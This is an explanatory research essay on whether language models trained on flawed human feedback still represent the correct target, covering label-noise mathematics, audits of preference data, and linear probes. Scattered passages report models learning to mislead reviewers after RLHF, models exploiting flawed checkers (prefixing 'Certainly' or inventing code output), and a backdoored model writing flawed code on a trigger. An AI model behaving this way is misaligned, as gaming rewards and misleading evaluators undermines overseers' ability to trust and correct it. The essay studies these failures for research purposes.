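# Do models trained on flawed human feedback still represent the intended target?

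## The question and the background it needs

Companies train language models partly on human judgements. People mark which of a model's answers are good, and further training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Some of these judgements are wrong. The mistakes can be random or follow a pattern, and the training data doesn't show which judgements are mistaken. A model trained this way may reproduce the mistakes. It may also learn what the people were trying to judge. It could do both, reproducing the mistakes in its output while representing the more accurate judgement somewhere in its internal computations.

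In a made-up case, a company's reviewers mark 1,000 of a model's answers as correct or incorrect. They are right about 800 of them. Their 200 errors are systematic, because they tend to approve wrong answers that are long and confident. The company then trains a second model on all 1,000 verdicts to judge new answers without the reviewers.

The company wants this model to learn the target function, "is this answer correct?", but it only has labels from a supervisor, meaning whoever or whatever supplies them. The trained model will probably approve a new answer that is long, confident and wrong, because the reviewers' verdicts favored such answers. To predict the verdict, though, it has to process the answer, and in doing so it may compute both that the answer is wrong and that reviewers will like it. Only the prediction about reviewers affects its output. The question is whether the model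 has learned only to predict verdicts or also represents whether the answer is correct, in a form that someone could read off. If it does represent this, the company could use the model to judge answers better than the reviewers who trained it.

### How feedback gets into a model

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous amount of text. The result, called a base model, continues text more readily than it answers questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. Its output includes George W. Bush's name, then runs on into scraps of web text about executive orders and calendar years. A model with further training outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops. This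 further training, which uses smaller and more carefully chosen data, is called fine-tuning.

The base model already had the right name before fine-tuning. Lambert describes a view that fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, and thinks it fits light fine-tuning better than the heavy training that frontier models now get. If the view holds for correctness, the 1,000 verdicts only have to identify something the model can already compute, rather than teach it what a correct answer is. Flawed verdicts might do that well enough.

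Much human feedback takes the form of comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This is easier than writing a good answer from scratch. It is also a weaker kind of evidence about truth, since, as Lambert notes, the chosen answer need only beat the alternative, and both can be wrong. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

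P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. The formula does not include correctness, so if reviewers prefer a long wrong answer to a short right one 70 per cent of the time, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. More data of the same kind will not shrink that gap.

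The made-up case is simpler because reviewers approve or reject each answer individually. The model outputs a probability p that an answer is correct, and training penalises it by −log p for each approved answer and −log(1 − p) for each rejected one. If reviewers approve a kind of answer 70 per cent of the time, the average penalty is smallest at p = 0.7, even if every answer of that kind is wrong.

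In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the first model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It adds to the reviewers' errors as well as passing them on, because the model is trained to produce new answers that score highly, and an answer that fools reviewers scores as well as one that deserves approval.

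### How often the feedback is wrong

The most direct measurements come from tasks with known correct answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), reviewers had three minutes to check a model's answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. Before RLHF, they misjudged 41 to 43 per cent of the passage answers and 31 per cent of the programs. After RLHF, they misjudged 48 or 58.5 per cent of the passage answers, depending on the reward model used in training, and 46 per cent of the programs. The 58.5 per cent error rate is worse than random guessing. Reviewers' approval of incorrect programs rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent, while the share of programs that were correct barely changed. The models were small and the reviewers had little time, so these figures shouldn't be read as today's error rates. The increase in errors is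 harder to dismiss, since the reviewers put in as much effort after RLHF as before.

Most human feedback has no known correct answers to check it against, so researchers have to audit it by collecting further judgments. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the human labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of comparisons, with the rankings of eight reward models. All eight models ranked the two answers in the opposite order to the human label on 7.11 per cent of pairs, and between five and seven did so on another 18.66 per cent, together just over a quarter of the dataset. In one pair, about what to buy a dog for Christmas, the answer labelled as better suggested asking the dog, while the other suggested a bed and some toys. Three people then judged a small sample again. Among the pairs where they and all eight models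 went against the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64 per cent to mislabelling. The rest included matters of taste and pairs in which both answers were bad.

A newer audit of the same dataset, in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), gives lower figures. A language model acting as the judge found fault with 14.9 per cent of randomly drawn training pairs and 18.4 per cent of test pairs. But judges differ in how strict they are. When Song and colleagues added two more language models for the test pairs, all three gave the same verdict only 48 per cent of the time, and they agreed on 38 of the 191 test errors that the first judge had confirmed. An audit of this sort measures disagreement with a particular judge, and that judge may itself be biased towards long answers.

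Careful human judgements fall in a similar range. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better comparison data, people working without AI tools matched a human-verified label on 81 per cent of the items with a fairly objective answer and 76 per cent of the more subjective ones. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations. They spent over an hour on each comparison on average and agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and two experts each found it independently with probability a, they would agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.71 when a is about 0.82. Neither assumption is quite true, because experts share blind spots and some comparisons are matters of taste, but 80 per cent is a reasonable accuracy to assume for the reviewers in the made-up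 case.

People also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to similar items, and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as a contradiction. They found contradictions in 19.91 per cent of such pairs in one dataset and 35.66 per cent in another. One person rated the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It's doubtful that there was any target for those ratings to match, which is one reason to keep to questions like "is this answer correct?", where an error is at least well defined.

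Some of these errors are systematic, so they don't average out over more labels. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters also judged content to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied how assertive a model's answers were and found that people preferred assertive answers and that assertiveness distorted their judgement of errors. In experiments that UC Irvine (2025) reported, participants trusted longer explanations more even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, and AI feedback the reverse. That may be fair as a comparison, but the results on length and confidence are hard to reconcile with calling the bias in human feedback "low". AI feedback costs a small fraction of what human feedback does,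 so the supervisor is now often another model.

Song and colleagues also trained a model on the uncleaned Anthropic-HH data and tracked how often it agreed with the recorded labels. It agreed on 71 per cent of clean pairs but only 41 per cent of the pairs that the judge had confirmed as mislabelled, even though it was trained on those labels. On the mislabelled pairs, then, it more often than not preferred the response that the label had rejected, presumably because the rest of the data and its pretraining outweighed the wrong labels. The result is partly circular, because Song and colleagues used the same base model to flag suspicious pairs, and the judge, also a language model, may share its biases. Still, training on a wrong label doesn't guarantee that a model adopts it.

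### Looking inside the model

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the one before, transforms it and passes the result on. These numbers are called activations, and a large language model computes thousands of them at every layer for every word it reads. In a typical reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, and training fits the weights to the reviewers' choices.

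A linear probe is nearly the same device, used for a different purpose. A researcher runs the trained network on a set of answers, records the activations at some layer, and, without changing the network, fits a new weighted sum that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In the made-up case, a weighted sum fitted to the verdicts and one fitted to the truth can use the same activations and still disagree about a long, confident, wrong answer. If the probe correctly classifies such answers when they weren't used to fit it, the activations contained the information, but whether that means the model represents the target is harder to settle.

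Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC is useful when correct and incorrect answers are unequal in number. If 70 per cent of answers are correct, a probe that gives every answer the same passing score is 70 per cent accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

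Earlier researchers had reported an AUROC of 0.993 for a probe that detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them whenever a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on wrong programs from their own model, which had gone through ordinary RLHF, and it did little better than chance. This result is a reason not to expect too much of probes, but it doesn't prove that RLHF erased anything, because a small model may never have represented its programs as wrong.

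Another way to measure success ignores the inside of the model and looks at what comes out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model play the part of the fallible reviewers. They trained a more capable "student" on the small model's labels, and trained a second copy of the capable model on true labels to see how well it could do at best, which gives the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

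PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60 per cent accurate, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling 80 per cent, the PGR is 10/20, or 50 per cent. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, errors included, would score zero, even if its activations still represented the target.

Two lines of research bear on this problem. Work on noisy labels trains networks on deliberately corrupted data, and *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports that the inner layers of these networks retain a surprising amount of what the corrupted labels obscured. Weak-to-strong training, the set-up used by Burns and colleagues, starts from pretrained models and trains them on labels from a weaker model. The weaker model's errors depend on the input, and Burns and colleagues point out that such errors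 are much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

The company with its 1,000 verdicts faces three questions. Do the labels contain enough information to recover the target despite their errors? Do the trained model's activations represent the target? If they do, can anyone extract it without already knowing the right answers?

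## Random errors and systematic errors

Whether the company's 1,000 verdicts contain enough information to recover the target depends more on which verdicts are wrong than on how many. If most reviewers would judge an answer correctly, a wrong verdict on it is an accident that further verdicts will outvote, but if most would judge it wrongly, further verdicts will only make the mistake look more certain.

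An error is random if nothing about the input predicts it. Every label then has the same chance r of being wrong, and if r is below one half, the labels for every input are right more often than wrong. An error is systematic if it follows a pattern in the input that makes the labels for some inputs wrong more often than right. Many real errors fall between the two, since reviewers may make more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones and still be right more often than wrong on each. Others are clearly systematic. After one RLHF run, Wen and colleagues' reviewers misjudged more than half of the passage answers, so the error rate must have been above one half on at least some of them.

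### Random errors cost data

Take all the answers of some kind, and let c be the share that are correct and v the share that reviewers approve. Reviewers approve an answer either by judging a correct one rightly or by judging an incorrect one wrongly, so

v = (1 − r)c + r(1 − c) = r + (1 − 2r)c

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

v − ½ = (1 − 2r)(c − ½)

When r is below one half, 1 − 2r is positive, so v is above one half exactly when c is. A model that fits the approval rates perfectly, and accepts the answers reviewers would approve more often than reject, therefore makes the same decisions as a model fitted to true labels. This holds even if r's exact value is unknown. However, the model's probabilities are wrong. At r = 0.3, for example, it gives 0.7 to an answer that is certainly correct.

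Random errors increase the amount of data needed. Random flips multiply the distance between v and one half by 1 − 2r, which is 0.4 at r = 0.3. The uncertainty in an estimated approval rate falls with the square root of the number of verdicts, so detecting a gap 0.4 times as wide takes about 1/(1 − 2r)², or 6.25, times as many verdicts. This factor is about 2.8 at r = 0.2 and 25 at r = 0.4. It grows without limit as r approaches one half, where verdicts carry no information.

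Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, extended the result to error rates that vary from one kind of answer to another. The best classifier stays the same if the error rate, r, is below one half everywhere and is equal for correct and incorrect answers of the same kind. This holds only for a cut-off of one half. If the company wants to accept only answers that are at least 90 per cent likely to be correct, the matching approval rate is 0.9 − 0.8r, or 74 per cent when r is 0.2 and 58 per cent when r is 0.4. The company can't set that cut-off without knowing r for each kind of answer.

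With more than two classes, the right label can remain the most common one even when most labels are wrong. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) shows that with ten classes this holds until 90 per cent of labels are wrong, provided the wrong ones spread evenly over the other nine classes. The paper also uses labels that people had given to small photographs in ten categories. In the worst set, 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these labels as if they were all true, using features from an image model pretrained without labels, and it still classified 95.7 per cent of test images correctly. They kept the pretrained features fixed because large networks trained in full on the same labels tend to memorise the wrong ones. They estimated that the labels favoured a wrong category on at most about 4 per cent of images, so most of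 the human errors did not make a wrong category the most likely label. However, naming the object in a photograph is much easier than checking a long argument.

### When reviewers err more on incorrect answers

Reviewers may be more likely to approve a bad answer than to reject a good one. Let a be the share of incorrect answers they approve and b the share of correct answers they reject, and suppose that both shares are the same for every kind of answer. Then

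v = a + (1 − a − b)c

As long as a + b is below 1, v rises with c, so answers that are more likely to be correct still get more approvals. The errors therefore don't change the ranking or the AUROC that a perfectly fitted model can reach. They do change the right cut-off, because an answer with an even chance of being correct now has an approval rate of (1 + a − b)/2 instead of one half. If reviewers approve 60 per cent of incorrect answers and reject 10 per cent of correct ones, the right cut-off is 75 per cent. A model that used one half would accept every answer, even though its scores separate good answers from bad ones. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which deals with the same problem in astronomy, describes the cut-off as the only real difficulty.

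Not knowing the error rates a and b can be a serious problem. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that, without them, the labels determine the best classifier only if there are two classes and they are equally common. The company could learn the rates directly from a few answers that are certainly correct or certainly incorrect. Otherwise, it could collect several verdicts on each answer. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) puts the minimum at 2C − 1 labels per item for C classes, which means three for approve-or-reject verdicts. But the labels have to be independent, and verdicts from three reviewers who share a bias toward long answers are not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that the state people are in while they rate can shift many raters in the same direction on the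 same kinds of prompt, and that a reward model is then likely to learn the shift.

Once the company has estimates of a and b, it can build them into the training penalty. Write L₊ for the penalty the model would get if the answer were correct and L₋ for the penalty if it were incorrect. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes a method by Natarajan and colleagues that replaces the penalty for an approved answer with

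[(1 − a)L₊ − bL₋] / (1 − a − b)

and the penalty for a rejected one with

[(1 − b)L₋ − aL₊] / (1 − a − b)

A correct answer gets the upper penalty with probability 1 − b and the lower one with probability b. In the average weighted by these probabilities, the L₋ terms cancel and leave L₊, the penalty that a true label would have given. For an incorrect answer, the average is likewise L₋. *Peer Loss Functions* itself proposes a penalty that doesn't require knowing a and b. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows that when a and b are equal, the correction doesn't change which classifier has the fewest errors, which agrees with the result for random flips.

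The correction assumes that one pair of error rates applies to every kind of answer, which isn't true of a weaker model's errors. When Burns and colleagues trained strong models on a weak model's labels, a loss function designed to resist noisy labels did no better than the ordinary one.

### The same error rate, worked twice

Suppose that 500 of the company's 1,000 answers are correct and 500 are incorrect, and that 200 of the incorrect ones are long and confident. The reviewers misjudge 200 answers. If their errors are random, they misjudge a fifth of each kind of answer. If their errors are systematic, they approve all 200 of the long, confident, incorrect answers and judge the rest correctly.

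| Kind of answer | Number | Approvals if errors are random | Approvals if errors are systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| Incorrect, long and confident | 200 | 40 | 200 |
| Incorrect, other | 300 | 60 | 0 |

With random errors, reviewers approve 80 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of incorrect ones, whatever their length. A model that fits those rates and accepts any answer with a predicted approval rate above one half judges every kind of answer correctly. Labels that are 80 per cent accurate can thus produce a model close to 100 per cent accurate. The 1,000 verdicts provide about as much information as 360 error-free ones.

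With systematic errors, reviewers approve all the long, confident, incorrect answers, just as they approve all the correct ones. The model that best fits the verdicts accepts both, so it is 80 per cent accurate. More verdicts would only make it more certain to accept these incorrect answers. Correcting for the average error rates doesn't help either. Reviewers approve 200 of the 500 incorrect answers, so a = 0.4 and b = 0, which gives a corrected cut-off of 70 per cent. The long, confident, incorrect answers are still accepted because their approval rate is 100 per cent.

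Real reviewers would catch some of these wrong answers. If there were 250 and the reviewers rejected 50, they would still make 200 errors. A model with a cut-off of one half would accept all 250 and be 75 per cent accurate, worse than the reviewers who trained it. A cut-off of 90 per cent would separate these answers from the correct ones, but the verdicts give no reason to choose it, because reviewers who wrongly rejected 50 good answers would have produced the same verdicts.

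A second company might want only answers that its customers will find convincing, and its reviewers might judge that perfectly. It could have exactly the same 1,000 verdicts on the same answers as the first company. No method that uses only the verdicts can distinguish the two companies, and a method that assumes errors are rare will give the first company the model the second company wants.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove a general version of this, and their construction works even with modest error rates. If a kind of answer is correct two thirds of the time, and reviewers' only error is to reject a quarter of the correct ones, they approve half of the answers overall. They also approve half if the answers are correct only one third of the time and their only error is to approve a quarter of the incorrect ones. The best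 decision is to accept in the first case and reject in the second, yet the verdicts look identical at any sample size. Adding other kinds of answer whose correctness is certain doesn't help, because reviewers may make errors at different rates on those. Im and Grigas conclude that learning from such labels requires either some clean labels or strong assumptions.

Zhu and colleagues bound the loss in accuracy. Suppose the labels favor the wrong class on a share ε of inputs. In the worst case, a method that uses only the labels can do no better than guess on those inputs, which lowers accuracy by ε/2 when there are two classes. Ordinary training that ignores the errors loses at most ε, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. In the made-up case ε is 0.2, so guessing would lose 10 points and ordinary training loses 20. This fairly small gap explains why Zhu and colleagues call ignoring the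 noise nearly optimal, though that holds only among methods that have no information beyond the labels.

A model that recovers the target here must therefore draw on something besides the verdicts. This might be pretraining, if the base model already separates correct from incorrect answers regardless of length, or it might be that the model learns some functions more easily than others. A single standard for all answers could be easier to learn than the same standard with an exception for long, confident ones, and training might then stop before the model fits the exception. Something like this may explain why Song and colleagues' model went against most of the wrong labels it was trained on. However, neither source is guaranteed to favor the target, and a flexible model with enough training will fit the exception too.

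### Six error patterns in one experiment

Burns and colleagues compared predictable and unpredictable errors in an appendix to their 2023 work. They recorded a mid-sized language model's activations on science questions and trained linear probes on them. The supervisor probes could use only the first k activations. The student probes could use all of them, so they could reproduce every judgement of their supervisor, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions with true labels, then used them to label another 13,000 for the students. The supervisors were between 57.6 and 84.5 per cent accurate, depending on k.

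The students barely improved on their supervisors. They also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can only happen if a student shares some of the errors. Burns and colleagues then flipped true labels at random to make labels as accurate as the supervisors', and students trained on these became substantially more accurate than their labels. The researchers also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. Students trained on the result reached about the accuracy of that supervisor's original labels, so training had removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own.

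In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels with the same error rate as a weak model but with the errors in different places:

- where the weak model itself was wrong
- on random examples
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- where that strong model was most confidently correct

The share of the performance gap that students recovered varied widely between these sets, so the error rate alone was a poor guide to the result. With a weak model's errors, students often moved towards the true labels at first and learned the errors later. With errors on the longest prompts, which most closely matched the errors of the company's reviewers, students learned the errors much faster. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

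Burns and colleagues also tried adding random noise to a weak model's labels, which might be expected to make its errors harder to imitate. The students matched the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. They also warn against reading much into the good results with random flips, since human errors on hard tasks are unlikely to be random. The models were from 2023 and the tasks were fairly simple, but the probe results follow so directly from the algebra that it would be odd if newer models reversed them.

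### What flips do to comparisons

Comparisons obey the same algebra, with one complication: what training fits is the margin between two scores. Suppose the better answer leads by a margin m, so that without flips people would choose it with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). If each choice flips with probability r, they choose it with probability r + (1 − 2r)P, and the best-fitting margin becomes

m′ = ln[(r + (1 − 2r)P) / (1 − r − (1 − 2r)P)]

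At a flip rate of r = 0.2, a margin of 1 shrinks to 0.57, a margin of 3 shrinks to 1.22, and no margin can exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. The order of the answers doesn't change, so random flips can greatly weaken the reward signal while barely affecting the results of a test that only counts which answer scored higher.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured both effects, but first tested how firmly people hold the preferences that go into such data. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of those pairs, the page asking them to justify their choice presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9 per cent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped answer as specific and accurate, although it described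 Lucifer as a planet. Psychologists call this choice blindness. It suggests that many of the choices were weakly held, but it doesn't show that 91 per cent of preference labels are wrong, because the participants had already chosen when the answers were swapped. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56 per cent of pairs.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models acting as judges, calmly telling each one that it had chosen the answer it had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. Some of the corrections depended on the model's written reasoning still being in view. When Wu had the judges give only a choice at first, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Open pressure had a much larger effect than calm misattribution. When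 Wu correctly stated the judge's choice and then urged it to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91 per cent. These models are older and often small, so current judges may well do better, but replacing people with models doesn't obviously make the labels more stable.

For the main experiment, Wu trained small reward models on Anthropic-HH after swapping a random share of the labels. Accuracy on unswapped test pairs fell by 0.9 points with 10 per cent of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent. The average margin fell much faster, halving at 16.3 per cent swapped for a model with 86 million parameters and at 32.6 per cent for one with 2 billion. The formula above implies that an ideal fit would halve small margins at 25 per cent and large ones sooner, so the larger model tolerated more swapped labels than an ideal fit would before its margin halved. The formula is only a rough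 guide to the effect of a single pass of training.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly gentle decline in accuracy. Its reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark when a quarter of the training labels were arbitrary, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532, close to chance, when all of them were. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and on difficult chat questions.

As the labels got noisier, Wu's smaller reward model relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30 per cent of the labels swapped. At 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information, it fell to 0.15 because the scores had bunched together, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores, was 0.39. Wu's headline comparison, between 0.16 and 0.39, mixes the two measures. Random swaps can't teach a preference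 for length, so the preference presumably comes from the pretrained model or the training process and becomes visible when the labels stop overriding it. This is a reason to doubt that a learner's own preferences will make up for gaps in the labels, since here they favoured longer answers.

Wu also used each corrupted reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, yet the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as the number of answers grew. The uncorrupted model was trained on Anthropic-HH with its existing errors, so these results don't measure those errors.

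### Errors that a model can exploit

In the cases so far, the answers were fixed and only the labels varied. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes the answers, so it can shift towards answers that the supervisor misjudges. The clearest experiments replace human reviewers with an automatic checker that rewards correct solutions, for example to arithmetic problems.

If the checker's errors are random, the earlier condition still applies. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that learning depends on the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of incorrect ones it accepts, which equals the earlier 1 − a − b. When this difference is positive, accuracy rises towards 100 per cent, and noise only slows the process. When it is zero, the model drifts, and when it is negative, accuracy falls towards zero.

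Systematic errors don't follow this rule. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with several decimal terms. Training with a perfect checker raises accuracy on this task from about 20 to 90 per cent. The researchers then gave the checker specific flaws. When it accepted any output that contained the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word, kept most of its correct reasoning and levelled off below the accuracy it should have reached. When the accepted word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code and made up the code's output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended largely on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and on whether it tended to accompany correct answers.

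A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer did less harm than one that accepted them on only one side, although the one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start. Another checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly every correct answer, but this only delayed learning. One of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. Because that model chose its own answers, it could move away from the kind that the checker mislabeled. False approvals are worse because they reward a model for continuing to give mislabeled answers.

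Some systematic errors are hard to exploit and act much like random noise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on flawed checkers, gives the example of programming tests that passed some wrong programs. The tests inflated the reward during training but didn't change accuracy on new problems, and the false approvals didn't become more common over 800 training steps. The synthesis also reports that judges with an accuracy of 81 per cent or less made a model worse than it was before training, while judges at 92 per cent or more improved it. The company's reviewers, at 80 per cent, would fall in the harmful range, but that range is rough at best because the pattern of errors matters so much.

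### Treating bad labels as outliers

If the bad labels are few and scattered, the training procedure can try to find them. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M that gives every comparison i its own offset δᵢ. If mᵢ is the reward model's margin in favor of the answer that the person chose, the probability of that choice becomes

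P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(mᵢ + δᵢ)))

A large offset explains away a choice that the reward model would otherwise find very unlikely. To stop the offsets from explaining everything, training adds a penalty of λ times their total size, which leaves most of them at zero. For a given margin, the best offset is

δᵢ = max{ln(1/λ − 1) − mᵢ, 0}

With λ = 0.25, the threshold ln(1/λ − 1) is about 1.1. If the reward model scores the chosen response more than 1.1 points above the rejected one, the comparison gets no offset. Otherwise, it gets just enough to bring the score difference plus the offset up to 1.1. In ordinary training, a comparison pulls on the margin with a force of 0.88 when the chosen response scores 2 points below the rejected one, and 0.12 when it scores 2 points above. With the offsets, R3M limits the force from any single comparison to 0.25.

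Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true rewards if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Their error bound includes the share of corrupted labels, so it shrinks to zero only if that share does. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a case where 20 per cent of the labels are wrong however large the dataset gets, whether the errors are random or systematic.

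The method beat ordinary training in nearly every condition on three simulated robot tasks. On the hopping-robot task with the heaviest random errors, it reached 65 per cent of the performance possible with true rewards, against 36 per cent for ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues also applied it to a 7-billion-parameter language model trained directly on human comparisons. Another language model rated its dialogue answers better than the starting model's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the model trained without the offsets.

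In the dialogue dataset, Anthropic-HH, only 1.2 per cent of comparisons received an offset. Audits by Yeh and colleagues and by Song and colleagues found a suspicious share several times higher. The choice of λ explains part of the difference, but a method that looks for labels inconsistent with the rest will also miss errors that are consistent with each other.

In the robot experiments, Bukharin and colleagues tested this directly by flipping the comparisons with the largest true difference in reward, which makes the errors fully predictable from the input. With about a quarter of the labels flipped this way, ordinary training reached 8 to 21 per cent of the possible performance across the three tasks. R3M did better, at 16 to 26 per cent, but both essentially failed. In text, however, Wu found that swapping the clearest 30 per cent of pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while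 swapping the least clear 30 per cent nearly destroyed it. The tasks and models differ too much to say why the results diverge, but neither result supports judging a dataset by its error rate alone.

The earlier example, in which reviewers prefer a long wrong answer to a short right one 70 per cent of the time, shows why R3M fails. With λ = 0.25 and a reward model that can give such pairs any margin, R3M increases the wrong answer's lead from 0.85 points to about 2.1. The 70 per cent of choices that favor the wrong answer then need no offset. The correct 30 per cent each get an offset of about 3.2, so R3M marks the correct labels as the outliers.

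## What it means for a model to represent the target

When reviewers approve every long, confident, wrong answer, the model can only learn that those answers are wrong from something other than the reviews. The company would look for any such knowledge in the model's activations, but it first has to decide what would count as finding it, because researchers use "represent" for at least three different claims.

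A model can represent the target in three senses. In the weakest, some probe can decode the target from the model's activations, given enough true labels. In the second, which is stronger, a simple probe fitted on few labels can decode the target and keeps working on new kinds of answer. In the third, the model uses the target, so changing this part of its activations changes its output. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation. It similarly distinguishes states that carry information, states that hold it in a usable format and states that the system actually uses. It doesn't treat the later senses as more correct, since different research needs different ones. The company mostly needs the second, because it wants to read a judgement about answers that its reviewers get wrong.

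### Decoding proves little

To test the first claim, a researcher fits a probe of any kind on plenty of true labels and checks it on answers it hasn't seen. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a philosophical paper that turns the idea of representation into experiments, explains what success shows. If half of the answers are correct, someone who knows nothing else is uncertain by one bit about each. The probe's average penalty, measured in bits, is an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, so

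information ≥ 1 − average penalty

A probe that is right 80 per cent of the time, and always 80 per cent confident, has an average penalty of 0.72 bits, so the activations contain at least 0.28 bits of information about correctness. A failed probe doesn't set an upper limit on that information, because a better probe might succeed.

Being able to train a probe to read correctness from a network's activations is weak evidence that the network represents correctness. The network computes its activations from the text, so they can't carry more information about correctness than the text does, but they usually keep most of it. When they keep the information a task needs, a powerful enough probe with enough labels can learn the task by itself, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A large probe trained on millions of sums marked right or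 wrong could learn to do arithmetic, and its success would be no evidence that the network can.

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task, which a probe can only solve by memorising. They were probing an early language model for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, so for the control they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe fails this test if it learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, while a probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The difference, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26 points for the first probe but only 4.5 for the second, whose high score on the real task could therefore owe much more to memorising.

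The company could build such a control with several answers to each question. It would assign each question a random verdict, shared by all its answers, then train the probe on some of the answers and test it on the rest. A probe that did well on this test might only be recognising questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for position, because internal states from early in a model's written reasoning were more likely to succeed when copied into another run. A second control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they were detecting more than position.

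*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, which makes them a poor match for real linguistic tasks. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that had appeared highly selective in other tests still scored 74 per cent on random labels. The paper's explanation is that random labels can be recoverable from the representation itself, so a high control score doesn't always result from the probe's own learning. Low selectivity is therefore better treated as a reason for caution about a probe's result than as proof that the result is wrong.

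A probe should also be compared with a predictor that has no access to the network's activations, rather than with chance. *Before the Choice* (2026) made this comparison, using a predictor that had only seven features of the text and the model's visible choice. The predictor scored 0.195 on the main test and the probe scored 0.020. If a probe can't beat such a predictor, its score is no reason to think that the network represents the target.

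### Reading the target on new kinds of answer

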